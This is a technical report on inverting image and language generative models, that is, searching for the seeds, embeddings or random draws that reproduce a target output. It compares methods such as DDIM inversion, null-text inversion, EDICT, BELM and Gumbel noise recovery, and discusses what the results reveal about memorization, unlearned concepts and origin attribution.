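# Inverting generative models to find out what they learned

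## What inverting a generative model means and what an auditor hopes to learn

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from a large collection of examples to produce new images, text or sound resembling them. Normally, a person types a prompt, the software adds some random numbers, and the model turns both into an output. Inverting the model means starting from a chosen output, such as a particular photograph, and searching for an input that makes the model produce it. People who edit pictures use inversion to bring a real photograph into a model, where they can alter it. Auditors use it to find out what a model contains, including material that its developers never meant it to keep or believe they have removed.

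In symbols, the generator is a function G. It takes a latent z, the internal input that the random numbers supply, and sometimes a prompt as well, and it returns an output G(z). For a target x, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, define inversion as a minimization:

ẑ = the z that makes L(G(z), x) smallest

Here L measures the difference between two images, and the difference that remains after the search is the reconstruction error. In normal use, z is drawn from a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian, in which each number in z is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula doesn't restrict the search to values of z that are likely under the prior.

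An early example shows both the appeal of inversion for auditing and a problem with it. In *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, Creswell and Bharath (2016) worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator that turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z), in a single pass. Their lists had 100 numbers. They started with a random z, compared G(z) with the target pixel by pixel, and repeatedly adjusted z to reduce the difference. In an expanded version of the paper, Creswell and Bharath (2018) used the results to see which attributes of a dataset a GAN could model. Reconstructions of red shoes with laces lacked the laces, and none of their three face generators could reproduce a face in profile. The average squared error on held-out celebrity faces was 0.118 for a plain GAN and 0.042 for an improved variant, which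 they took as a sign that the variant represented faces better. They also warned against training a second network to do the inverting, since that network may have its own defects, which an auditor would then blame on the GAN. But the 2016 experiments had included handwritten characters from 20 writing systems that were absent from the training data, and most of those reconstructions were sharp, so a good reconstruction did not show that the GAN had been trained on the target.

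### Today's generators and their inputs

GANs have largely given way to diffusion models and autoregressive models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain, the designer first fixes a process that gradually turns data into noise, and the model learns to run it in the opposite direction. In a common form of training, the software takes an image x_0 and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

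x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The weight a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so late steps are almost pure noise. The network receives the mixture and the step number and learns to predict ε. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. In this report, "seed" means that starting noise, written z_T, although in image software it often means the whole number that initializes the random number generator. Some sampling procedures add no further randomness, so the seed and the prompt together determine the image. A search can vary the seed, the prompt, or the numerical vectors that the software converts the prompt into.

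Most current image models work on compressed codes rather than directly on pixels. The codes come from an autoencoder, which has an encoder network that compresses an image to a small code and a decoder network that turns the code back into an image. As *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) explains, developers usually train the autoencoder, freeze it, and then train a diffusion or autoregressive model on the codes alone. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model that many audits use, codes and seeds each have 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values.

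The compression affects an audit in two ways. First, the autoencoder keeps objects but discards exact texture, so a field of grass comes back as a slightly different field of grass, and some reconstruction error remains however good the search is. Second, an auditor can search for a code instead of going all the way back to a seed. This is much easier, but it bypasses the diffusion network, so success reveals something only about the decoder.

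Autoregressive models produce their output piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, which in a language model are words or fragments of words. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is a product:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · p(x_3 | x_1, x_2) · …

A network estimates the probability of each possible next token from the tokens so far, and the software draws one accordingly. It can do this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as wide as that token's probability, and picking the token whose segment contains a random number. The latent of a language model is then the list of those random numbers. Autoregressive image models work the same way once a tokenizer has turned the image into discrete tokens, each standing for a vector in a fixed list called the codebook. A search can vary the prompt, the random draws or, for images, the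 tokens and their vectors.

### Three questions for an audit

An auditor who holds some item x may want to know whether the model memorized it, meaning that the model stored that particular training example beyond what it could predict from general patterns. *SolidMark* (2025) distinguishes near-identical copies of a whole training image from outputs that repeat only certain objects or people in it, and notes that neither notion has a precise mathematical definition. Inversion lets an auditor look for memorization without one, by comparing errors. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) inverted generators on their training images and on similar images kept out of training. For GANs trained on 26,000 celebrity faces, the two sets of errors were almost indistinguishable. For generators trained to tie each image to its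 own latent, the gap was large with 128 training images and had nearly disappeared at 8,192. The held-out images served as matched controls, which are comparable items known to be absent from the training data. Without them, the errors on the training images would have been hard to interpret.

An auditor may also ask whether the model can still produce things like x. Developers sometimes modify an image model so that it no longer draws nudity or imitates a certain painter, and they usually check the result by typing the forbidden words. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for a seed that still yields the forbidden picture. The paper calls the model's ability to produce that picture "memory", whether or not the picture was ever in the training data. Finding such a seed therefore does not show memorization, since a model may be able to draw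 churches without having stored a photograph of one.

The auditor may also ask whether the model generated x, which is called origin attribution. If it did, some latent produces x exactly, and a good search should get close to it. Webster and colleagues reported that every network they analysed could reproduce its own outputs verbatim. The error should be larger for an image from a camera or another model, and the test's reliability depends on how much larger.

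### Existence, typicality and cost

A successful inversion proves that some input makes the model produce the target, or something very near it. A failed inversion does not prove that no such input exists, because the search may have got stuck. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, could not reliably invert a whole 15-layer GAN, so they inverted only its later layers. They reasoned that the later layers can produce everything the whole generator can, so the generator cannot produce an image that the later layers cannot. People and fences were missing from the reconstructions of church photographs.

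Showing that some input makes a model produce the target is weak evidence that the model learned it. A language model gives every token some probability, so unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, some list of random draws will produce any given text, even gibberish the auditor has just typed. Image models raise a similar worry. A seed in Stable Diffusion has as many numbers as the code from which the decoder rebuilds a whole picture, so it can hold a lot of information about the target. Because the search for a seed uses the target throughout, some of what appears in the output may come from information the search put into the seed.

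An inversion is more telling if the input it finds is typical, meaning that normal use might draw something like it. For a Gaussian prior, an auditor can partly check this by computing the input's length as a vector. A random vector of 16,384 standard Gaussian numbers has a length very close to 128, the square root of 16,384, and almost always between 126 and 130. A latent of length 200 is a valid input, but no user will ever draw one. No user will draw the all-zeros latent either, even though the probability density is highest there, so a high likelihood alone can mislead. A latent of the right length may still be atypical, for instance if neighbouring numbers are correlated.

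Even when inversion finds a typical latent, it doesn't show how many other latents produce the same image. A heavily memorized image may come from a large share of latents, while an ordinary one may come from only a tiny neighbourhood of them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) use this difference to measure memorization in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*. They look for a distribution of noise that reproduces the target image every time, and score the image by how close that distribution can come to the prior.

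An auditor may also want to know how difficult the search was, measured by the computation, model access and outside help it needed. Ma and colleagues point out that looking for copies by ordinary sampling can take up to millions of generated images, and inversion can avoid most of that work. Difficulty also affects risk, since a member of the public with only a prompt box cannot run a search that needs the model's weights. But an easy search is poor evidence of memorization by itself, because a flexible decoder can make one easy for almost any picture. Nearly every disagreement discussed below is about whether an experiment has established existence, typicality or ease of search, and whether its conclusion requires a different one.

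### Two meanings of "model inversion"

The security literature uses a similar term, "model inversion", for something else. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves it for attacks on classifiers that reconstruct a representative of a class. For example, an attacker adjusts an image until a face-recognition system reports a certain person's name, and so obtains a likeness of that person. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more broadly as the recovery of training data, or of sensitive characteristics, from a trained model. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) uses it for the recovery of training samples from a generative model. In all these uses, the attacker wants training data they don't have. In this report, inversion, also called latent inversion, means starting from a target output the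 auditor already has and looking for the input that produces it.

Training data extraction and membership inference are different from both. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), training data extraction means prompting or sampling a model repeatedly until it outputs training examples, without optimizing the inputs. Membership inference means determining whether a given item was in the training set. A model can have trained on an image once without memorizing it, so membership does not imply memorization.

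### How the results are measured

Most studies report pixel-level accuracy as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR equals 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference per pixel value. Higher is better, and each extra 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in MSE. Rusanovsky and colleagues count 25 decibels or more as high quality, and 25 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 14 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Shifting a finely textured picture sideways by a few pixels lowers PSNR sharply, even though a person would call the two pictures the same.

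The SSCD score is more tolerant. SSCD, a neural network built to detect copied images, turns each image into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of two such vectors, with 1 for a perfect match. *Finding NeMo* (2024) treats a score above 0.7 as verbatim memorization, which is the usual threshold, though only by convention. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) mentions a looser threshold of 0.5 and cautions that the score is prone to false positives. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raises the threshold to 0.85 because embryos look much alike.

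Membership inference and origin attribution give yes-or-no answers, so they need different measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC can make a test look better than it is. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports an AUC of about 0.81 for both its membership attack and a simpler baseline, but its attack caught far more training images when false alarms had to be very rare. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for judging attacks at very low false-alarm rates, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly there.

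The usual figure is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR), which is the share of true cases a test catches when it wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even at that rate, false positives can outnumber correct detections. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 images, 100 of which were in the training set, with a test that catches 20% of training images at that setting. It will flag 20 images correctly and 99 wrongly.

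## How diffusion models are inverted

Inverting a diffusion model means retracing its denoising steps from the finished picture back to the seed. This requires a sampler (the procedure that applies the network step by step) that adds no randomness. Early diffusion samplers added fresh noise at every step. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that the same trained network also works without this noise, and called the resulting sampler DDIM. Most inversion methods run DDIM, or a similar sampler, in reverse. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) compares ways to do this.

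### Running DDIM backwards

Stable Diffusion works on codes, so let z_0 be the code of a finished image, z_t the same code with the noise of step t mixed in, and ε̂(z_t, t) the network's prediction of that noise. A DDIM step begins by subtracting all the predicted noise, which gives a guess at the clean code:

ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂(z_t, t)) / √a_t

The sampler then adds the same predicted noise back, in the smaller amount that belongs to step t − 1:

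z_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · ε̂(z_t, t)

Substituting the guess into the second line gives a short form, in which A_t and B_t depend only on the noise schedule:

z_{t−1} = A_t · z_t + B_t · ε̂(z_t, t)

The sampler can skip some of the steps used in training. If it uses 50 of 1,000 steps, "t − 1" means the next of those 50.

To go backwards, the auditor knows z_{t−1} and wants z_t. Rearranging gives

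z_t = (z_{t−1} − B_t · ε̂(z_t, t)) / A_t

but the unknown z_t also appears on the right, as the input to the network. DDIM inversion gets round this by giving the network the code the auditor already has, so that ε̂(z_{t−1}, t) replaces ε̂(z_t, t). (Some versions also replace the step number t with t − 1.) The auditor encodes the image to get z_0, applies the formula until the last step, and takes the result as the seed.

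The substitution makes each z_t wrong by B_t/A_t times the difference between the two noise predictions. Both factors shrink roughly in proportion to the step size, so the error of a single step shrinks with the square of the step size, as *The Causal Round Trip* (Wu, Wang and Li, 2025) proves. The errors accumulate because each slightly wrong code is the input to the next step. Halving the step size cuts each error to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total error should fall by about half.

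Song and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, with a model that works directly on pixels and takes no prompt. They inverted each test image, regenerated it, and measured the mean squared error. The error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000, which means PSNR rose from about 19 to 26 to 40 decibels. With enough steps, then, plain DDIM inversion lost almost nothing on this model. By the small-step argument, doubling the steps should have cut the squared error to about a quarter, but it only roughly halved.

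### What guidance does to accuracy

Text-to-image models are harder to invert, mainly because of classifier-free guidance, a technique for making pictures follow their prompts more closely. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt's embedding C (the vectors the software converts the prompt into) and one with the embedding ∅ of an empty prompt. The sampler combines them:

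ε̃ = w · ε̂(z_t, t, C) + (1 − w) · ε̂(z_t, t, ∅)

When the guidance scale w is 1, the sampler uses only the prediction made with the text prompt. At Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5, it takes 7.5 times that prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction made with an empty prompt, which magnifies any difference between the two.

*EDICT* (Wallace, Gokul and Naik, 2022) measured the reconstruction error of DDIM inversion on 5,000 captioned photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 50 steps and no prompt, the mean squared error was 0.030, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. With the caption and full-strength guidance, it was 0.42, a PSNR of only about 10 decibels. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 lowered the error without a prompt to 0.019 but raised the guided error to 0.51.

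They traced the failure to the difference between the two predictions. Each prediction by itself kept almost the same direction from one step to the next, which DDIM inversion relies on. But the difference between them changed direction erratically at the noisier steps, and guidance multiplies that difference. Inverting with guidance switched on may also produce a seed that lies outside the Gaussian distribution, according to *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues, 2023).

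An auditor can avoid most of this by setting w to 1 for both the inversion and the regeneration. The finding then applies to the model with guidance off, which is not how most people use it.

### Refining each step

The circular equation for z_t has a standard numerical remedy, fixed-point iteration, and Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNoise*, apply it at every inversion step. They start with the ordinary DDIM estimate of z_t, which is closer to the truth than z_{t−1} was, and feed it to the network to get a better noise prediction. That prediction gives a better estimate of z_t, and so on:

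z_t^(k+1) = (z_{t−1} − B_t · ε̂(z_t^(k), t)) / A_t

If the estimates stop changing, they have solved the equation, and a DDIM step from z_t leads back to z_{t−1}. The estimates aren't guaranteed to converge in general, but they do if a small change in z_t produces a smaller change in the right-hand side. Garibi and colleagues found that this condition held in SDXL, a larger successor of the first Stable Diffusion models. Because the estimates don't always improve steadily, ReNoise averages the last few.

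The extra work improves the result even when the total amount of computation stays the same. On 3,865 photographs, with 100 passes through SDXL's network, 50 plain inversion steps and 50 generation steps gave 26.0 decibels, while 20 steps in each direction and 60 passes of refinement gave 29.9. The gain matters more for models trained to generate in one to four steps, where neighbouring codes differ greatly and the DDIM substitution is poor. On one such model, SDXL Turbo, reversing the sampler without refinement gave 11.8 decibels, nine refinements per step gave 19.7, and averaging raised that to 21.5.

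Garibi and colleagues noticed that their accurate seeds were hard to edit with, which they attribute to noise predictions that no longer resemble uncorrelated Gaussian noise. When they added a penalty on correlations between pixels, accuracy on SDXL Turbo dropped from 21.5 to 18.4 decibels. An audit that searches only for a close match can therefore drift away from typical latents, and keeping the search near them makes the match worse.

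ReNoise recovered the lost accuracy, reaching 22.1 decibels, but an auditor should treat that result with caution. The SDXL Turbo experiment used a sampler that adds noise at each step, so the inversion returns a seed plus a list of noise vectors. If each vector is defined as the error in the network's prediction at that step, the sampler retraces the inversion exactly. Some earlier editing methods did this. The noise vectors may then hold much of the picture, in which case the reconstruction shows little about the network. ReNoise only moves the vectors partway toward those values, because replacing them completely made editing worse.

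### Changing the empty prompt

Null-text inversion, the method of Mokady and colleagues, leaves the DDIM seed alone and repairs the path from the seed back to the picture. They first invert the image with w = 1 and save every intermediate code, z*_0 to z*_T. Then they generate from z*_T with w = 7.5. At each step, gradient descent adjusts the empty-prompt embedding ∅_t until the guided step lands close to the saved code:

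minimize over ∅_t: ‖ z*_{t−1} − z_{t−1}(z̄_t, ∅_t, C) ‖²

Here z̄_t is the code that generation has actually reached, so each step can correct errors left by earlier steps. The prompt's embedding and the network's weights stay fixed. On 100 captioned photographs, about 250 rounds of gradient descent per image, which took one minute on an A100 graphics processor, gave high-quality reconstructions. With 500 rounds, the reconstructions came close to the best quality the autoencoder allows.

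This result is convenient for editing because the user can change a word in the caption and keep the rest of the picture. It is weaker as evidence about a model. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, an embedding has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, and the method fits a separate embedding at each of 50 steps. That gives almost three million adjustable numbers, about 180 times as many as in the code they help to reproduce. Mokady and colleagues also tried giving each photograph a caption drawn at random from the dataset, and the reconstructions still converged to the autoencoder's limit, so the caption evidently mattered little to the match. A person typing prompts could never supply such a list of embeddings, so the input as a whole is atypical even if the seed looks ordinary.

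*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) skips the optimization by using the prompt's embedding C in place of ∅. The two terms of the guidance formula then contain the same prediction, and because their weights, w and 1 − w, add up to 1, the sampler behaves as though guidance were off. The method is therefore as fast as plain DDIM inversion, and no more accurate. In a comparison by Garibi and colleagues, both took 9 seconds, ReNoise took 13 seconds, and null-text inversion took 3 minutes. Null-text inversion and negative-prompt inversion both alter the empty prompt, so neither can help with SDXL Turbo, which doesn't use classifier-free guidance.

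### Samplers that reverse exactly

Another way out is to replace DDIM with a sampler whose steps one can undo by algebra. EDICT, the sampler that Wallace and colleagues designed, keeps two copies of the noisy code, x and y, and updates each with a noise prediction made from the other:

x_{t−1} = A_t · x_t + B_t · ε̂(y_t, t)
y_{t−1} = A_t · y_t + B_t · ε̂(x_{t−1}, t)

Going backwards, the auditor knows x_{t−1} and y_{t−1}. The only unknown in the second line is y_t, so the auditor can solve for it and then use the first line to get x_t. Every code fed to the network is one the auditor already has, so no approximation is needed.

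With few steps, though, the copies drift apart and the pictures deteriorate. EDICT therefore averages the copies after every step, with a weight p of about 0.93 on each copy's own value. Averaging shrinks the gap between the copies by a factor of p², so undoing it stretches the gap by 1/p². Over 50 steps, this alone multiplies the gap by about 1,400, enough to make rounding errors visible, so Wallace and colleagues switched to double-precision arithmetic to keep those errors small. Their reconstruction error then matched the autoencoder's own to six decimal places, with or without guidance.

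Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *BELM*, reach exact reversal with a single chain of codes by letting each step use two earlier ones. Their formula is simplest after rescaling: let z̄_i = z_i/√a_i, measure the noise level as √(1 − a_i)/√a_i, and suppose that this level changes by the same amount h at every step. Their recommended sampler, O-BELM, then reduces to

z̄_{i−1} = z̄_{i+1} − 2h · ε̂(z_i, i)

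and its inverse is

z̄_{i+1} = z̄_{i−1} + 2h · ε̂(z_i, i)

The noise prediction comes from the middle code, which is available in both directions. Real noise schedules have unequal steps, so the full formula adjusts its weights to account for them.

Exact reversal does not guarantee good pictures. Wang and colleagues generated 30,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored them by FID, a statistical distance from real images (lower is better). With 10 steps, DDIM scored 21.4, EDICT 85.8 and O-BELM 18.2. With 50 steps, the scores were 18.9, 21.3 and 18.0. *Rex* (2025) calls EDICT generally unsuitable in practice because its single-step error shrinks only in proportion to the step size. O-BELM's single-step error shrinks with the cube of the step size. EDICT also needs twice as many network evaluations as DDIM. *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023)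 points this out and proposes BDIA, an exact sampler that needs less computation.

Inverting a real photograph with EDICT yields two noisy codes that usually differ slightly, and inverting it with O-BELM yields the last two codes in the chain. Exact reconstruction is guaranteed only when generation starts from both codes. In normal use the software draws one seed and derives the second starting value from it, so someone who starts with only one of the recovered codes may get a somewhat different picture. The algebra also works for any network and any target, so an auditor can't infer anything about training from a perfect reconstruction and has to examine the latents themselves.

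### The autoencoder's share of the error

Even an exact sampler only returns the code, so the detail that the autoencoder discards stays lost. In Stable Diffusion v1, going from 786,432 pixel values to 16,384 numbers is a 48-fold reduction. (In bits it is about 24-fold, if each pixel value takes 8 bits and each number in the code takes 16.)

When Wallace and colleagues encoded their photographs and immediately decoded them, with no diffusion, the error was 0.0153. The autoencoder therefore accounted for about half of the 0.030 error they got from DDIM inversion with 50 steps, and about four fifths of the 0.019 error with 1,000 steps. An auditor who compared only the final pictures would blame the diffusion network for losing detail it never received. The auditor can avoid this by using the error from encoding and decoding the target as a baseline, or by comparing codes instead of pictures.

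Baselines are hard to compare between papers. Wang and colleagues report an autoencoder error of 0.004 on similar photographs, using a version of Stable Diffusion with the same autoencoder. Both papers give the pixel range as −1 to 1, but their errors differ by a factor of almost exactly four, as would be expected if one of them had actually used 0 to 1.

The encoder's output is not necessarily the best code for a picture. With the decoder's weights, an auditor can search for a better one by gradient descent on

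‖ D(z) − x ‖²

where D is the decoder and x the target. The usual starting point is the encoder's output. Each round takes one pass forward and one back through the decoder, whereas the same kind of search for a seed would have to carry gradients through the decoder and every denoising step. Rusanovsky and colleagues consider simple optimization of that sort too heavy for current diffusion models, which is why they and others invert step by step. Mokady and colleagues mention improving the code as a possible extra but leave it out, since it would tie their method to one model. The search is more useful for origin attribution, where LatentTracer, for example, relies on it: a decoder should be able to reproduce its own outputs almost perfectly. Like any search for a code, it tests only the decoder.

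### Searching the text embedding, and one seed or many

Textual inversion searches the prompt side. Gal and colleagues introduced it in 2022 so that users could teach a model a new object, such as a particular toy, from three to five pictures. The search uses the loss that trained the model, but holds the weights fixed and adjusts an embedding:

minimize over C: the average of ‖ ε − ε̂(z_t, t, C) ‖² over random noise ε and random steps t

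In each round, the software adds fresh noise to the target's code, runs the network to predict that noise, and adjusts C to improve the prediction. After enough rounds, C should steer the network towards the target from many starting points.

Mokady and colleagues tried a version of this for reconstructing a single photograph. It converged much more slowly than null-text inversion and gave poor reconstructions. They attribute this to the loss, which requires the embedding to lead every noise vector to the same picture, while null-text inversion only has to work from one. When they instead optimized the prompt's embedding around a single saved path, reconstructions were about as good as with null-text inversion, though a few tokens often absorbed the visual content.

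Testing how large a share of seeds leads to a picture is harder than finding a single seed and poorly suited to editing, but it tells an auditor more. InvMM, the memorization measure by Ma and colleagues, does this with a distribution of seeds. Rusanovsky and colleagues recover several distant seeds for the same image.

"The same image" has to mean a near copy here. Wang and colleagues show that if the network's predictions change smoothly enough, the equation that DDIM approximates has exactly one path through any starting point. In the limit of small steps, two different seeds therefore never produce identical codes, but the codes can be so close that no one could tell the pictures apart. An auditor who reports many seeds should say how much the resulting pictures differ and how typical each seed is.

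When a search finds an embedding that reproduces the target, the embedding itself also needs to be checked. An embedding found by gradient descent usually doesn't correspond to any words, and its tens of thousands of adjustable numbers can hold a good deal of information about the target. Using a caption as the prompt and searching only over the seed gives the search less room to encode the target.

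### What access each search needs

Someone with the model's weights can run all of these searches. Some need only forward passes, while others also need gradients, which take more memory and which a company is less likely to offer to outside auditors.

| Method | What the search changes | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | The seed | Encoder, noise predictions for any input, noise schedule |
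| ReNoise | The seed and, with some samplers, the added noise | The same, with several predictions per step |
| Null-text inversion | One empty-prompt embedding per step | Gradients through the denoising network, control of guidance |
| EDICT, O-BELM | A pair of noisy codes | Noise predictions and the freedom to replace the sampler |
| Decoder inversion | The code | Gradients through the decoder only |
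| Textual inversion | The prompt's embedding | Gradients through the denoising network |

None of these inversion methods works through a prompt box alone. Even a service that lets users choose a seed typically accepts a whole number, from which it generates the 16,384 starting values. Inversion recovers a list of the values themselves, and almost no such list corresponds to a whole number the service would accept. To verify a result, an outsider would need to submit the starting noise directly and set the number of steps, the sampler and the guidance scale, since changing any of these can change the picture.

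### Flow-based models

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, are flow-based: they learn a velocity instead of a noise prediction. In the common version, called rectified flow, training mixes a code and noise in a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1:

z_t = (1 − t) · z_0 + t · ε

The network learns to predict the direction of travel, ε − z_0. Generation follows the predicted velocity v̂ from t = 1 down to 0 in steps of size h, and inversion follows it upwards:

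generation: z_{t−h} = z_t − h · v̂(z_t, t)
inversion: z_t = z_{t−h} + h · v̂(z_t, t)

The unknown z_t again appears on both sides, so the simple method evaluates the network at the wrong point. If the path from seed to picture were perfectly straight, the velocity would be the same at both points and the error would vanish. Training on straight mixtures often makes the generated paths straight enough for fewer steps, but not perfectly straight, because many mixtures cross at the same point and the network can only learn their average direction.

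The repairs carry over because an auditor can convert between noise and velocity predictions. By the mixing formula, the noise equals z_t + (1 − t) times the velocity. Fixed-point iteration works as before, and a midpoint step, z_{t+h} = z_{t−h} + 2h · v̂(z_t, t), is exactly reversible. *Rex* generalizes this by connecting exact diffusion inversion with older work on reversible solvers for differential equations. It builds a family of reversible Runge–Kutta-type solvers, including some for samplers that add noise.

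The autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 keep 16 values at each position instead of 4, so a 512 by 512 image is reduced 12-fold, to a code of 65,536 numbers. Less of the reconstruction error should then come from the autoencoder, but the seed is also four times larger and can hold more of the target. Flow-based generators also tend to use transformers, and editing tools take advantage of this. Chen and colleagues describe DiT4Edit, which uses a more accurate solver to invert in fewer steps, and Stable Flow, which injects attention features (intermediate results inside the network) into selected layers so that the unedited parts of a photograph stay the same. An auditor who uses such a tool should turn off feature injection, because features taken from the target would improve the reconstruction regardless of which seed the inversion had found.

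## How autoregressive models are inverted

An autoregressive model has no single input that corresponds to a diffusion model's seed, so an auditor can search for any of several things: the random draws that selected the tokens, the tokens that produced an image, a prompt, or the text that produced the model's hidden states. Hidden states are the vectors the network computes as it reads. The search for random draws almost always succeeds, but a prompt that yields the target may not exist.

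### The random draws

Dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments is one way to pick a token at random. Another is the Gumbel-max trick, which makes the randomness easier to recover. For every token v in the vocabulary, the software draws a noise value g(v), adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the v with the largest ln p(v) + g(v)

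The noise comes from the standard Gumbel distribution. The software draws it by taking a random number u between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). About 98% of the results lie between −1.5 and 4.6. Sampling with this noise picks each token with exactly the probability that the network gave it.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to recover suitable noise for any text, including text that a person wrote. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the text continues with C. The auditor first draws C's total from the standard Gumbel distribution and gets, say, 0.5. The auditor then draws totals for A and B from Gumbel distributions centred on their own log-probabilities, allowing only values below 0.5. Subtracting the log-probabilities gives the noise:

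| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Recovered noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.357 | 0.157 | −0.200 |
| B | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.609 | −1.000 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.303 | 2.803 | 0.500 |

If the software samples again with this noise, it picks C. The auditor repeats the procedure at each position in the text, using the network's probabilities given the preceding tokens.

How likely is fresh noise to pick C? The total of a token with probability p stays below a value y with probability exp(−p·e^(−y)). For C to win with a total of y, its own total must land there and the totals of A and B must both stay below. Multiplying the density for C by those two probabilities gives

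0.1·e^(−y)·exp(−0.1·e^(−y)) × exp(−0.7·e^(−y)) × exp(−0.2·e^(−y)) = 0.1 × e^(−y)·exp(−e^(−y))

The expression after 0.1 on the right is the standard Gumbel density, which has a total area of 1. Adding up over all values of y therefore leaves 0.1, the probability the model gave C in the first place. (The same expression explains why the auditor could draw the winning total from the standard Gumbel distribution.)

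The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities at each position. If A kept a probability of 0.7 and C kept 0.1 for three steps, fresh noise would produce AAA with probability 0.343 and CCC with probability 0.001. The share of all possible noise that leads to a text equals the model's probability of that text. A single pass through the network computes this share exactly, so finding a particular set of noise values adds no further information. For a diffusion model, the corresponding share of seeds is hard to estimate.

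Checking whether the recovered noise is typical doesn't help either, because it measures the likelihood indirectly. The noise on the chosen token averages about 0.58 − ln p, which is 0.93 for A and 2.88 for C. Summed over a text, these averages equal the negative log-likelihood plus about 0.58 per token.

The inversion fails only if the software excludes a token that appears in the text. If the software allowed only the two most likely tokens in the example, no noise could produce C, but an auditor could see that from the probabilities without searching for noise.

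Recovered noise is more useful for comparing models. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise behind a text under one model and replay it in an altered version, so that differences in the new text come from the alteration rather than from new random draws. They edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, to place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed the noise from 75 of the original model's sentences about the Louvre in Paris. Of the new sentences, 54.6% put the museum in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris. Unrelated details also often changed. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same kind of replay to rewrite student work as if it had earned a different score.

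Sampling with segments gives each text the same probability as sampling with Gumbel noise, but replaying the recovered noise in an altered model can produce different texts under the two methods. The recovered noise, and these comparisons, therefore depend on the chosen sampling procedure as well as on the model.

Dao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Noise Inversion for Next-scale Autoregressive Text-based Image Editing*, apply inversion to image models. Their method, VARIN, encodes a picture as tokens, recovers noise for those tokens, and reuses part of that noise with a new prompt to edit the picture. Many choices of noise will reproduce the original, because each right token only needs the highest total of network score plus noise. The simplest choice sets the right token's total to 0 and all other totals to large negative numbers. This works whatever the network predicts, but the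 resulting noise looks nothing like ordinary Gumbel noise and is hard to edit with.

VARIN instead draws the right token's total around that token's log-probability and makes every other total lower by at least a margin τ. Dao and colleagues normally set τ to 18, because a smaller margin preserved less of the original picture during editing. With fresh noise, even a token with probability 0.7 would have a total at least 18 above all the others only about once in 28 million draws. VARIN's noise is therefore highly atypical too, but deliberately, because it has to preserve the source picture during editing.

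All these kinds of noise reproduce the tokens exactly. But when an image model called HART was tested on 700 pictures, the reconstructions reached only 26.0 decibels. Since the tokens were exact, the autoencoder caused all of the loss.

### The tokens behind an image

Before an auditor can compute the likelihood of an image, or recover noise for it, the image has to become tokens. Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, set out the usual steps. An encoder E turns the image x into a grid of vectors f. For each position in the grid, the software finds the nearest of the codebook's vectors c_1, …, c_N and records its number as the token:

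t_ij = the n that makes ‖f_ij − c_n‖ smallest

To get an image back, the software replaces each token with its codebook vector and passes the grid through the decoder.

An auditor who encodes an image that the model generated wants to recover the tokens the model used, but often gets different ones. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 token sequences with Taming, an early autoregressive image model, decoded them into images and encoded the images again. On average, 66% of the tokens were unchanged. This fell to 31% when the images were strongly JPEG-compressed before re-encoding, and to 1% when they were flipped horizontally.

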